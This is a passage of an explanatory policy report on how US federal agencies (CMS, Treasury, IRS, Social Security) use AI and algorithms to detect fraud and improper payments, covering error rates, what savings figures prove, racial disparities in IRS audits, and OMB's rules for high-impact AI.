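CMS's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, WISeR, uses AI to review treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud. It began in January 2026 and will run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine, implants that stimulate nerves, and skin substitutes for covering wounds. It excludes emergency care and treatments that would be risky to delay.

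Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorisation, which is approval before treatment. Under WISeR, a provider can request it, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. If the claim is denied, the provider or the patient may have to cover the cost of care already given.

CMS chose one technology company for each state, and the company's software compares each request and its supporting records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. AI does not make the final decision to refuse payment, and a licensed clinician must make any recommendation against payment, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Cohere Health, the company for Texas, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care. WISeR can therefore be more automated for approvals than for refusals. This protects patients better than the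 reverse, but when the software does not approve a request, the clinician receives it as one that has already failed a check.

The companies earn a percentage of the savings from care that their reviews prevent. KFF found that the average skin substitute service cost about $21,200 in 2024. If a company's share were 10%, it would earn about $2,100 for refusing one and nothing for approving it. CMS says it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to the public radio report *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (HPPR, 2026). Patients who give up on a treatment don't add to the appeal rate, so appeals are an incomplete safeguard. Providers with a strong record of approved requests may later become exempt from review.

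Early complaints were mostly about delay. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who travelled about ten hours over two trips to get one spinal injection. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports an Ohio urology executive's estimate that requests took two weeks, compared with the 72 hours CMS intended. The newsletter opposes the model and relays an investigation by The Washington Post. It also reports that 62% of first-time requests in Texas were approved. The other 38% were not necessarily all wrongful or final refusals, since some requests may have lacked paperwork.

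CMS's records support some of the complaints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records and received about 1,800 pages. They show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems such as slow responses and technical failures, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Critics also say that busy clinicians may defer to the software's assessment.

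WISeR has reduced the use of the services it covers. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared changes in the six participating states with changes in the rest of the country. In the first six months after launch, spinal steroid injections fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the other covered services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison measures the effect of the whole approval requirement, not AI alone, so some of the fall might have happened even if people had reviewed every request by hand.

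On 9 June the House Appropriations Committee voted to bar CMS from spending federal money on WISeR or similar models, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). Committee members feared that the payment terms would encourage refusals, and the model had critics in both parties. The Senate has rejected attempts to end it. Brandt has since acknowledged that "a lot of things about WISeR" are not working, and said the lessons CMS has drawn include the need for continuous oversight of the technology and human clinical review.

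## How do the Treasury, the IRS and other agencies use AI against fraud?

Outside Medicare, most federal fraud-detection software flags cases for an official to judge, much as CMS's Fraud Prevention System does. The main exceptions are at the IRS, where software can hold a tax refund before any employee has looked at the return.

### Screening Treasury cheques

The Treasury makes payments for most federal agencies. In 2024 about 2% of them were paper cheques, which thieves can steal from the post and alter. Federal News Network's *Treasury giving agencies a fighting chance to prevent fraud*, an interview with David Lebryk, then the department's fiscal assistant secretary, describes a machine learning model that screens these cheques. The model looks for anomalies, such as a foreign address or bank account, or a payee who has never received a government cheque. The Treasury alerts the bank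 to flagged cheques in close to real time, and the bank decides what to do. By spring 2024 the Treasury had run about 40 million cheques through the model.

This is the third degree of automation, in which a tool recommends an outcome, but the person who acts on the recommendation works for a bank rather than a federal agency. Honest payees can show the same warning signs as fraudsters. For example, a flood survivor who gets a FEMA grant by cheque may never have had a federal cheque before. If the bank holds the money, the survivor has to argue with staff who did not build the model and may not know why it flagged the payment. Lebryk said the Treasury was working to reduce false positives, but he gave no error rate.

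The Treasury began using AI on cheques at the start of fiscal 2023 and credited it with recovering over $375 million that year (Treasury Department, *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*). For fiscal 2024 it claimed $1 billion (Government Executive, 2024), about a quarter of the $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments it said it had prevented or recovered by all methods. Testifying for the Treasury, Miskell (2026, *Statement of Renata Miskell*) gave a total of over $1.9 billion in cheque fraud for fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined.

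If the figures are comparable, 2025 accounted for about $900 million of Miskell's total. That total also includes payments that the Treasury prevented, so the 2025 amount was smaller if the $1 billion for 2024 covered only recoveries. Either way, the yearly amount seems to have stopped growing. The Treasury recovers this money from banks, and Miskell described the payments as "potentially fraudulent".

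### Do Not Pay and the new screen before payment

Do Not Pay, a service run by the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, addresses a different problem, agency payments to ineligible recipients. The law requires agencies to use it to check whether payees are eligible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments*. Its records cover deaths, ineligible organisations and invalid bank accounts.

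The service mainly matches records, although GovCIO Media & Research's *AI-Based Tools Help Treasury Fight Fraud, GAO Report Says* mentions that it uses machine learning for this. Matching can involve some estimation. If one file lists "Robert Diaz Jr" and another lists "Roberto Diaz" at an old address, someone has to set a rule for deciding whether they are the same person.

When the service finds a match, the paying agency decides whether to pay. Lebryk said the Treasury could not make that decision for so many payments, and that some people who are matched should still be paid. A match therefore only provides information, which is the first degree of automation, unless an agency treats it as final.

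Few agencies made full use of the service. Miskell testified that in fiscal 2024 only 4% of federal programmes had completed the legal steps for access to all its databases. OMB simplified those steps in August 2025, and Miskell said in January 2026 that the Treasury was on track to bring every large agency and federal programme into the service by the end of September.

Executive Order 14249, which President Trump signed in March 2025, added a check that agencies do not have to request. The Treasury now screens payment files before agencies formally certify that the payments are proper. It confirms that the accounting codes are valid and the account has enough money. Miskell said the Treasury was also introducing checks that the payee is alive, owns the bank account and has a valid identification number.

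The Treasury's check for payments to dead people has covered over 885 million payments worth nearly $2.7 trillion, according to the department's *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals*. The Cato Institute's *Treasury’s Do Not Pay System Prevents Nearly $100 Million in Payment Errors* (2026) reports a July 2026 Treasury announcement that Do Not Pay had stopped more than 4,900 payments to dead people since March 2025, worth $99 million, or about $20,000 each on average.

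These payments are so rare that even a tiny error rate would matter. If the check wrongly matched one payment in a million to a death record, it would flag 885 payments to living people out of 885 million. An agency can correct such a mistake before it certifies the file, but only if someone there reviews the match. If the payment stays blocked until someone objects, the check has reached the fourth degree of automation, in which a tool acts unless someone intervenes.

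Lebryk wanted the government to score every payment for how likely it is to be legitimate. Miskell said the Treasury was developing "risk-based indicators" to help agencies interpret the results of Do Not Pay. Such scores would turn a lookup into a prediction, and each agency would have to decide where to set the threshold.

### How the IRS chooses individual returns to audit

GAO counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. Of these, 43 were meant to detect fraud or improve tax compliance, and 18 of the 43 were in operation. In most of the 43, software gives a risk score or recommends an audit or investigation, and an official decides whether to pursue it, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). How much the official does before the IRS contacts the taxpayer depends heavily on the type of return.

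Audit selection for many individual returns starts with the Discriminant Index Function (DIF), a formula dating from 1969 that scores each return for how much an audit is likely to find. The IRS builds it from research audits of a representative sample of taxpayers. IRS managers do not regard the formula as AI, although it learns from past cases with known outcomes, as many AI models do. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), explains the process. About 29% of the field audits that one IRS division closed in fiscal 2023 had started with a DIF score.

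High-scoring returns then go through "classification", which determines what to audit on each return. Employees used to do this by hand, but they reached different answers on the same returns. The IRS replaced them with a machine learning model after comparing the two in a controlled trial. The model trains on nearly all individual returns for the year and estimates what each line should show, based on the other lines. The further the reported amount is from the estimate, the higher the line's risk score.

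Suppose a plumber reports $30,000 of vehicle costs, and the model predicts $9,000 for a return like his. The vehicle line would get a high score and could be one of the three issues the model flags for an examiner. The amount may still be correct, since a rural plumber might drive all day. The examiner and a manager can ignore the model's suggestions or add issues of their own.

A person can easily overrule this recommendation, but automating the step may have removed an earlier chance to do so. Employees who classified returns by hand could find that a return had nothing worth auditing. The model sends its top three issues with every selected return, so the examiner now seems to be the first person who can decide that. The IRS moved 14 of these employees to audit work and estimated that this would bring in about $26 million a year in additional tax.

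The IRS has also piloted a model that would choose which returns to audit. Its audits raised more tax per hour of work than those chosen by the existing method, but a larger share ended without any change to the return. This share, called the no-change rate, is the IRS's main evidence of how often it audits people who filed correctly. As of May 2025, managers had not decided whether to use the model.

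### Companies and large partnerships

For corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million, a similar model compares each line of a return with an expected value and gives the return a risk score. The IRS uses it to pick cases for new examiners. Employees review the returns the model identifies without seeing its scores, which makes their review more independent. Only returns that they also consider high-risk become available for audit.

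The IRS uses another model to find outliers among the largest partnerships, which often have layers of partners that make income hard to trace. The agency identified 1,617 potential large partnerships for tax year 2021. By April 2024 it had selected for audit 82 that the model rated as high-risk, with average assets of more than $10 billion. It was also reviewing a sample of those the model had rated as no-risk, which can show what the model misses.

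Both models rank cases, which is the second degree of automation. The organisations they affect can usually afford accountants, and several people handle each case before an audit begins, so these organisations have much more protection than low-income families.

### Tax credits and frozen refunds

The IRS pays some tax credits even when they exceed the tax owed. The best known is the Earned Income Tax Credit for low-paid workers. Returns claiming it made up 78% of the audits that the office checking such credits planned for fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024).

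The IRS selects most of these audits with a system called the Dependent Database. Its rules flag signs of error, such as two returns that claim the same child. It also compares returns with a federal register of child support orders and with Kidlink, a Social Security Administration database that links newborn children to their parents. A model then scores the flagged returns, and the IRS automatically audits them from the highest score down until it has filled its planned workload.

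The IRS conducts these audits by mail. In most cases, it audits the claim before paying the refund and freezes the credit until the audit ends. A grandmother might claim the credit for a grandson who lives with her. Kidlink records parents and children, so it cannot confirm her relationship to the boy. The child support register may still list him with his mother, because the IRS relies on families to report changes. If the resulting score is high enough, the IRS sends the grandmother a letter asking for proof and holds the credit. If the letter goes to an old address and she never replies, she loses the credit.

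The software selects the return itself rather than recommending it to an official, and the freeze follows unless the taxpayer proves her claim, so the system is at the fourth degree of automation. GAO noted that the employees who conduct the audits have no part in writing the selection rules. This separation prevents an examiner from targeting someone, but it does not add human review between the score and the letter.

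From fiscal 2017 to 2022, the IRS closed 25% to 36% of these audits because the taxpayer had not responded. It counted them as audits that changed the return, which may have made its selection look more accurate than it was. If 100 of 1,000 audits end with no change and 300 end with no reply, the no-change rate is 10%, but it would be 20% if a third of the people who did not reply were eligible. IRS officials acknowledged that some probably were, but said past research did not suggest a large number.

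The IRS replaced the scoring model in 2024. In a pilot, the new model had a lower no-change rate, but a high share of the audits it selected ended without an adequate response from the taxpayer. It may therefore be finding both people who file incorrect returns and people who do not answer letters. This is one reason the system has drawn scrutiny since researchers found that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at higher rates than others.

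The IRS found in 2011 that the child support register was not reliable enough to deny a credit without an audit, but it still uses the register to choose whom to audit. Officials regard the register as a strong indicator of risk. Distinguishing between denying a credit and starting an audit is reasonable if the audit only means answering questions, but less so if it also freezes the refund.

GAO also found two IRS fraud tools that make a decision without human review. One pauses a refund when the return may involve identity theft, and an employee later reviews the risk factors and decides whether to release the money. The other decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged as at risk of identity theft. GAO doesn't mention a later employee review for the second tool.

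### Does the IRS know whether its models work?

TIGTA concluded in May 2025 that the IRS could not readily show whether its newer models improved its audits overall. The IRS had tested the models beforehand but had no adequate process for measuring their performance in use, and it did not always feed the results of finished audits back into them. With that feedback, the IRS could, for example, stop a model from suggesting issues where examiners consistently find nothing wrong. Complex audits take over a year, but TIGTA considered their results worth using despite the delay.

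The IRS agreed to improve its monitoring if staffing allowed. By May 2025 its research and analytics office had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, and the team that oversees AI had lost over three-quarters of its staff. Even if examiners continue to check individual cases, fewer people remain to notice if a model gets worse.

GAO reported in 2024 that the IRS was also testing AI to select the research audits on which its older formula, DIF, relies. The AI could find errors with fewer audits. But if it mostly picks returns that already look suspicious, the IRS will have to correct for that bias to learn how often ordinary taxpayers make mistakes.

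### Disability reviews and pandemic payments

The Social Security Administration must periodically check whether people on disability benefits still qualify. It has long used statistical models to estimate who is most likely to have recovered, which is a different question from who has committed fraud. People with high scores get a full medical review, while many others get a short questionnaire that can lead to one. After the full review, a person decides whether benefits should end. A wrong score can put a sick person through a stressful review, but it does not stop the benefit.

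The government paid pandemic loans and unemployment benefits quickly and looked for much of the fraud afterwards. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a council of inspectors general, built analytics tools for its investigations. Tools like these can find patterns that no single application reveals, such as 20 businesses using the same bank account. A match gives investigators a lead but comes too late to stop the payment. The Small Business Administration's 2026 pilot with Palantir, described earlier, also looks for fraud in loans the agency has already made.

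Unemployment benefits were especially hard to check because each state runs its own programme. Lebryk said that matching claims across states could show whether one person had applied in three of them. For the pandemic stimulus, the Treasury did use data before payment, sending some of the money to trusted bank accounts where people already received federal payments. Lebryk said this reduced fraud and was easier for recipients, so verification can speed up payments as well as stop them.

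| System | Data | Method | What a flag triggers | Who reviews it | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury cheque screening | Cheques and payees' past payments | Machine learning | Alert to the bank | The bank | 3 |
| Do Not Pay | Death, eligibility and bank records | Record matching | Notice to the paying agency | The agency | 1, or higher if the agency treats a match as final |
| Treasury death check | Payment files and death records | Record matching | Possible stop before payment | The agency, before it certifies | 3 or 4 |
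| IRS individual classification | Individual tax returns | Comparison with expected amounts | Three issues for the audit | Examiner and manager | 3 |
| IRS company and partnership models | Business tax returns | Search for anomalies | Closer look at the return | Employees, before an audit | 2 |
| IRS Dependent Database | Returns, child support and birth records | Rules, then a risk score | Audit by post, usually with the credit frozen | Examiner, during the audit | 4 |
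| IRS identity theft check | Tax returns | AI | Paused refund | Employee, after the pause | 4 |
| Social Security disability reviews | Beneficiaries' records | Statistical score | Full medical review | Medical reviewers | 2 |
| Pandemic analytics | Loan and benefit applications | Matching and pattern searches | Investigation after payment | Investigators | 2 |

### More shared data in 2025 and 2026

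Most of these checks depend on records that another agency collected for a different purpose. Executive Order 14249 attributes fraud partly to agencies' difficulty in getting accurate data (Federal Register, 2025). The order directs the Treasury to reduce barriers to access. According to a brief summary by PRIA (2025), a regulation-tracking service, it may also let the Treasury waive, as far as the law permits, some requirements for computer matching (the comparison of agencies' records about individuals).

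After the pandemic, a Treasury team tested 19 new data sets that it believed could prevent about $28 billion in improper payments. Adding a database to Do Not Pay used to take a year or more, and Miskell said it now takes a few months. In August 2026 the Treasury added business registrations from OpenCorporates, a company that collects corporate records (Bureau of the Fiscal Service, *New Do Not Pay Dataset Strengthens Program Ability to Prevent Improper Payments*, 2026). Agencies can use the data to find firms that have closed or were invented to obtain federal money. A genuine firm whose registration lapsed because of late paperwork could look the same.

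States are also getting more federal data. The Treasury now supports PARIS, a system that looks for people who receive public benefits in more than one state. PARIS identified about $1.3 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2025. In November 2025 it began checking death records for 19 states, which the Treasury expected to prevent another $156 million in improper payments. The Treasury planned to include all states in 2026. Its trial access to the full death file was due to end that year, and in January 2026 Congress passed a bill to make the access permanent.

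The Treasury also wants access to some tax information through yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person's income was below a certain amount in a given year. This would reveal much less than sharing the whole return. But a benefits official who receives only a "no" cannot see whether it comes from an outdated return or a mistyped number, and the applicant may find the answer hard to contest.

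Putting more records in one place also makes a security failure more harmful. In early 2025 an employee of the Treasury's Department of Government Efficiency team had access to three federal payment systems, according to GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026). A single mistaken entry can also affect several programs, so a living person wrongly listed in the death file could lose a Treasury payment, state benefits and, from January 2027, Medicaid coverage.

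## How often are fraud flags wrong, and what do the savings figures prove?

A wrong entry in a federal file or a poor risk score can cost an honest person a payment, but agencies rarely publish how often this happens. The IRS is one exception. In 2023 and 2024, more than half of the tax returns its identity-theft filters flagged were legitimate. Agencies are more willing to publish how much money their systems have saved, but those totals can't replace an error rate because they can include payments stopped by mistake.

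### From a million claims to a reviewer's desk

Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, and 1% of them are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each flag, clearing 60% of the false flags and upholding 95% of the correct ones.

| Stage | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Share that is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
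| All claims | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| Flagged by the model | 8,000 | 19,800 | 29% |
| Still flagged after review | 7,600 | 7,920 | 49% |

The review takes about 4,600 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Afterward, the agency is still holding up 7,920 honest claims and has let through 2,400 fraudulent ones, 400 of them because the reviewer cleared them.

The agency could truthfully call this model 97.8% accurate, since it sorts 978,200 of the million claims correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate.

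The result depends heavily on the reviewer's assumed success rates. If the reviewer cleared only 20% of the false flags, 15,840 honest claims would stay on hold and only 32% of the remaining flags would be right. A later section covers experiments on how well people review flags.

### A measured error rate at the IRS

The IRS used 76 identity-theft filters in the 2025 filing season. They select returns with features of known and suspected thefts, and the IRS generally holds the refund until it can confirm who filed. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), an average of 59% of the selected returns were legitimate from 2018 to 2022. The share fell to 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024.

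The problem looks much smaller as a share of all returns. In 2024 the filters selected 2.4 million legitimate returns, or 1.4% of the 163.5 million filed. That is roughly the chance that an honest filer gets flagged, whereas the 52% is the chance that a flag is wrong.

The other 48% includes both confirmed thefts and unresolved cases. Of the 4.4 million returns selected in 2024, the IRS had confirmed 185,000, or about 4%, as identity theft by late December. It had not determined whether roughly 1.8 million others were legitimate or fraudulent. Many of these probably came from thieves who ignored the letter asking them to prove their identity, but some may have come from honest people who never received it. The precision of the filters in 2024 was therefore between 4% and 48%.

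Widening a filter can add more wrong flags than right ones. In 2024 the IRS changed its filters to catch more of one type of theft, which TIGTA's report redacts. The number of returns flagged in that category rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%. By these figures, about 114,000 of the 185,000 additional returns, or 62%, were legitimate. The IRS had not found the other 70,000 or so to be legitimate, so the change may still have been worthwhile.

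The IRS tries to clear selected returns without making the taxpayer respond. It cleared 955,000 this way in 2024 and most of 2025, but it still sent 3.7 million letters in 2024 alone. Once people had proved their identity, the IRS processed their returns within 13 days on average. TIGTA did not measure how long it took people to prove their identity. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress*, the phone line for these taxpayers had a 29% level of service, the IRS's measure of how many callers reach an employee, compared with 87% on the IRS's main lines.

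IRS officials defend the filters by pointing to the harm caused by missed thefts. A victim whose account already holds a fraudulent return waits about 18 months for the IRS to resolve the case. That is a good argument for tolerating many false flags, provided that wrongly flagged taxpayers can get them cleared quickly.

### Why agencies rarely know their error rate

The IRS can estimate how often these flags are wrong because it asks each person whether they filed the return, a question with a clear answer. It is much harder to establish whether a doctor's billing was dishonest or a grandmother's claim was valid, and several features of fraud work obscure the answer.

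Agencies rarely check cases that the software did not flag. In the worked example, the agency would see 27,800 flagged claims but would not know about the 2,000 fraudulent claims the model missed. To estimate how many it missed, the agency would have to check a random sample of the 972,200 unflagged claims, of which only about one in 490 is fraudulent. A sample of 10,000 would turn up about 21 frauds and take nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes per claim. Few managers would spend staff time on this when they already have flagged claims waiting for review.

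The IRS does pay for such checks on tax returns through its National Research Program, which audited about 13,500 to 15,500 randomly chosen returns a year from 2010 to 2014, almost line by line. These audits can reveal errors that the ordinary selection methods miss. Auditing only suspicious returns could not reveal them, however many the IRS audited.

The IRS also misses errors when it lacks records to check returns against. During the 2024 filing season, about 15 million of the 20 million returns reporting pension and retirement income arrived before the IRS had the payers' reports. Those returns claimed over $46 billion in refunds. Payers have until 31 March to file their reports, and TIGTA recommended asking Congress for an earlier deadline. The IRS agreed. For these returns, getting the data earlier might help the IRS catch more fraud than a better model would.

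Past investigations can also distort future ones. Suppose two counties have the same number of claims and the same amount of fraud, but a model initially flags 200 claims in the first and 100 in the second. If investigators judge every flagged claim correctly and confirm fraud in 30% of them in each county, they will record 60 frauds in the first and 30 in the second. A model trained on those records will rate the first county as twice as risky because more of its claims were investigated, and will flag more claims there the next year.

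Many flagged people never contest the flag, and agencies may treat their silence as evidence of wrongdoing, as the IRS did when it counted unanswered credit audits as errors found. IRS researchers found that Black taxpayers were less likely than others to respond to the agency's letters, according to GAO's *Tax Enforcement*. GAO thought low-income people might also respond less, for reasons such as frequent moves. Because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it could select the kinds of people who don't answer letters instead of the kinds who break the rules.

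GAO also found that some risk scores in the Dependent Database, which selects most credit audits, varied by sex, and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations. In January 2025 the IRS planned to report three versions of its no-change rate, two of which would leave out some or all of the unanswered and poorly answered audits. It also planned to assess the reliability of its birth and child support data by July 2025.

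Even a properly calculated no-change rate can fall without the model getting better. If the IRS plans fewer credit audits, it audits only the claims with the highest risk scores, and a larger share of those should contain errors.

### What "saved" means

Agencies count money at several points between a flag and the end of a case, and they use different words for each.

| Word | What the agency counts | What the figure leaves open |
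|---|---|---|
| Suspended or on hold | Payments it has temporarily withheld | Whether it will have to release the money |
| Prevented or avoided | Payments it believes it would otherwise have made | What would really have happened |
| Identified | Payments it has judged improper after making them | Whether it will get them back |
| Referred | Billing linked to cases sent to law enforcement | How much of the billing was fraudulent |
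| Recovered or collected | Money it has got back | How much it missed, and what honest people lost |

In the first three months of 2026, CMS identified $850 million in Medicare overpayments through medical review but collected $216 million through reviews after payment, some of it probably from earlier cases. CMS measures its referrals to law enforcement by the amount the suspects billed, which can exceed both what Medicare paid them and what they obtained by fraud.

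One case can also appear in several totals. Suppose CMS suspends $10 million in payments to a supplier, revokes its enrolment, refers $30 million of its billing to prosecutors and eventually collects $4 million. Each action would produce its own figure, and adding them together would count some of the money more than once.

Suspended payments are the weakest evidence of fraud, since CMS may still have to release them, and prevented losses are only an estimate. Recovered money is stronger evidence, but the amount depends as much on who can repay as on who cheated. An established clinic that made a billing mistake is easier to collect from than a criminal who has closed his bank account, so a programme that recovers a lot of money may be collecting mostly from honest providers.

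The worked example shows how savings can rise as decisions get worse. Suppose each claim is worth $500. With the reviewer, the agency stops 15,520 claims worth $7.8 million, of which $3.8 million is fraud. If it removed the reviewer and stopped every flagged claim, its savings would rise to $13.9 million. Only $200,000 of the extra $6.1 million would be fraud, and honest claimants would lose the rest. Savings can also rise because there is more fraud to stop. If the number of fraudulent claims doubled, the same model would save more money without getting better at finding them.

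A savings figure is more useful if the agency counts only cases it has confirmed. In 2024, the IRS's identity-theft filters selected returns claiming $42.5 billion in refunds, but the agency reported protecting $4.2 billion, which appears to cover only confirmed thefts. The IRS also separated confirmed from potential thefts in its results from a partnership through which states and tax companies alert it to new schemes. In fiscal 2024, those alerts led it to stop $9.2 million in refunds on confirmed identity-theft returns and identify another $49.3 million on potential ones. The combined total is more than six times the confirmed amount.

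Dollar amounts can also help measure a model if auditors have checked each case. GAO wanted the IRS to consider revenue as well as the no-change rate, because the no-change rate counts a $50 mistake the same as a $5,000 one. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a paper on IRS audit models, describes the older selection algorithm as predicting whether a taxpayer has misreported, so it has the same limitation. But revenue covers only the audits that took place, so the IRS would still need random audits to learn what it missed.

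### Who gets audited

Error rates can also differ between groups of people, which even an accurate overall figure would hide. The most thorough federal evidence concerns race and tax audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million individual returns for tax year 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. The team, which included researchers from Stanford University, the Treasury and the IRS, released a working paper in January 2023, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in its first issue of 2025.

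The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each filer was Black. They used the filer's first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents:

P(Black | first name, surname, area) ∝ P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(area | Black) × P(Black)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The researchers did the same calculation for non-Black people and scaled the two results so they add to 1. The method assumes that names and areas are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not strictly true. The researchers also estimated race from the area alone and got similar results.

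They then used these probabilities to calculate audit rates in two ways. The first method divides each filer between the groups, so someone with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black filer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This mixes the groups and tends to understate the difference in their audit rates. The second method fits a straight line to the audit rate as the probability rises from 0 to 1, and takes the difference between the line's two ends. It tends to overstate the difference, because filers with higher probabilities may face more audits for other reasons, such as lower incomes.

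The true difference should therefore lie between the two results. The researchers tested this on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The records supported the assumption for all taxpayers together and for those claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit.

By the first method, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. Across the two methods, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. Results were similar for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit. Black taxpayers made 21% of claims for the credit but faced 43% of the related audits, according to Fortune (2024).

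### Why the gap arose

The IRS did not use race to select returns, and it selected most audits of these claimants automatically. The researchers found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often even among claimants who had underreported their taxes by similar amounts, so differences in what people owed did not fully explain the gap.

To find the cause, they used nearly 72,000 random audits, which show the errors in returns whether or not the returns had looked suspicious. They simulated different ways of choosing the same share of credit claimants for audit. Some simulations ranked returns by the errors the random audits had found, as if the IRS could know those errors in advance, and others ranked them by a model's predictions.

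| How the IRS would choose credit claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, if known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underreported tax, if known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underreported tax, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

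The direction of the gap depends on what the IRS is looking for. The Dependent Database is used to flag people who claim credits they are not entitled to, and many of those errors involve children. By the first method, random audits found an error in the dependents claimed on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of other claimants' returns. This is probably in part because the rules fit some families badly. For example, someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim that child. The people who underreported the most tax were mainly hiding business income and were disproportionately not Black.

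The choice of target explains only part of the gap. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed the most in credits, the gap would have been about 1.1 percentage points instead of nearly 2. Prediction errors may account for part of the rest. The birth records that the IRS uses to check family relationships were much more likely to lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers. A father who lives with his child can therefore appear to be making a false claim.

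The study measures how often the IRS audited people, but not how many of those audits were mistaken. Its finding about prediction errors is only suggestive, partly because IRS rules restricted what the researchers could reveal about the real selection model. The simulations also assume that the IRS could carry out a very different set of audits. Auditing a credit claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Pursuing total underreported tax would raise the cost of auditing credit claimants nearly tenfold, although the researchers calculated that the extra tax detected would far exceed this increase.

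Official error figures may have encouraged the IRS's emphasis on credits. Estimates put improper payments at around a quarter of Earned Income Tax Credit spending. In a September 2024 letter (Treasury Department, 2024), an advisory subcommittee on audit disparities argued that reports of improper payments had led Congress, GAO and TIGTA to press for more audits of people who claim the credit. The researchers note that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other errors.

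### What the IRS changed

In September 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told Congress that internal work had confirmed the study's general findings (Werfel, 2023). He said the IRS would substantially reduce its postal audits of refundable credits in the next fiscal year and had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. He also promised to pursue dishonest tax preparers, whose customers are disproportionately low-income people and people of colour. In a speech that month, he said the IRS used estimates of race only to study past audits and would never use them to choose whom to audit (Werfel, 2023, *Prepared Remarks*).

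Cutting the number of audits reduces the burden on honest claimants but does not make the selection fairer. If the IRS halved its audits of credit claimants and chose them in the same way, the percentage-point gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants would halve, but Black claimants would still be about three times as likely to be audited.

The selection method therefore matters more. The IRS replaced its scoring model in 2024 and also planned two pilots, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). One would start in fiscal 2025 and test a machine learning model that could replace the Dependent Database's rules for credit claims, with results expected about a year later. The other began in August 2024 and uses mail audits to check credit claimants with questionable business expenses. This follows the study's suggestion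 to look beyond children, and it may show whether the IRS can check business claims cheaply.

The IRS also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing Social Security numbers for parents, which helped considerably with mothers. Many fathers' numbers were still missing, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

As of May 2025, the IRS had no results showing that these changes had narrowed the gap. It had done a preliminary analysis of the new scoring model but thought it was too early to report findings before most of the audits had closed. It had also not set measurable goals or decided how it would use the results. Officials said they would compare future audits with the disparities in the published studies, and after TIGTA's audit they agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

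## When do federal AI rules treat a tool as part of the decision?

OMB requires agencies to test an AI tool, monitor it and give people access to a human review if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. Whether these rules apply to a fraud score therefore depends on how staff use it. Agencies decide whether their own tools are covered, and several reclassified tools as not covered around the April 2026 deadline for the safeguards.

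### The principal-basis test

The current rules come from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum of 3 April 2025 numbered M-25-21. It sets two conditions for high-impact AI. The output must serve as a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of these:

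- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources

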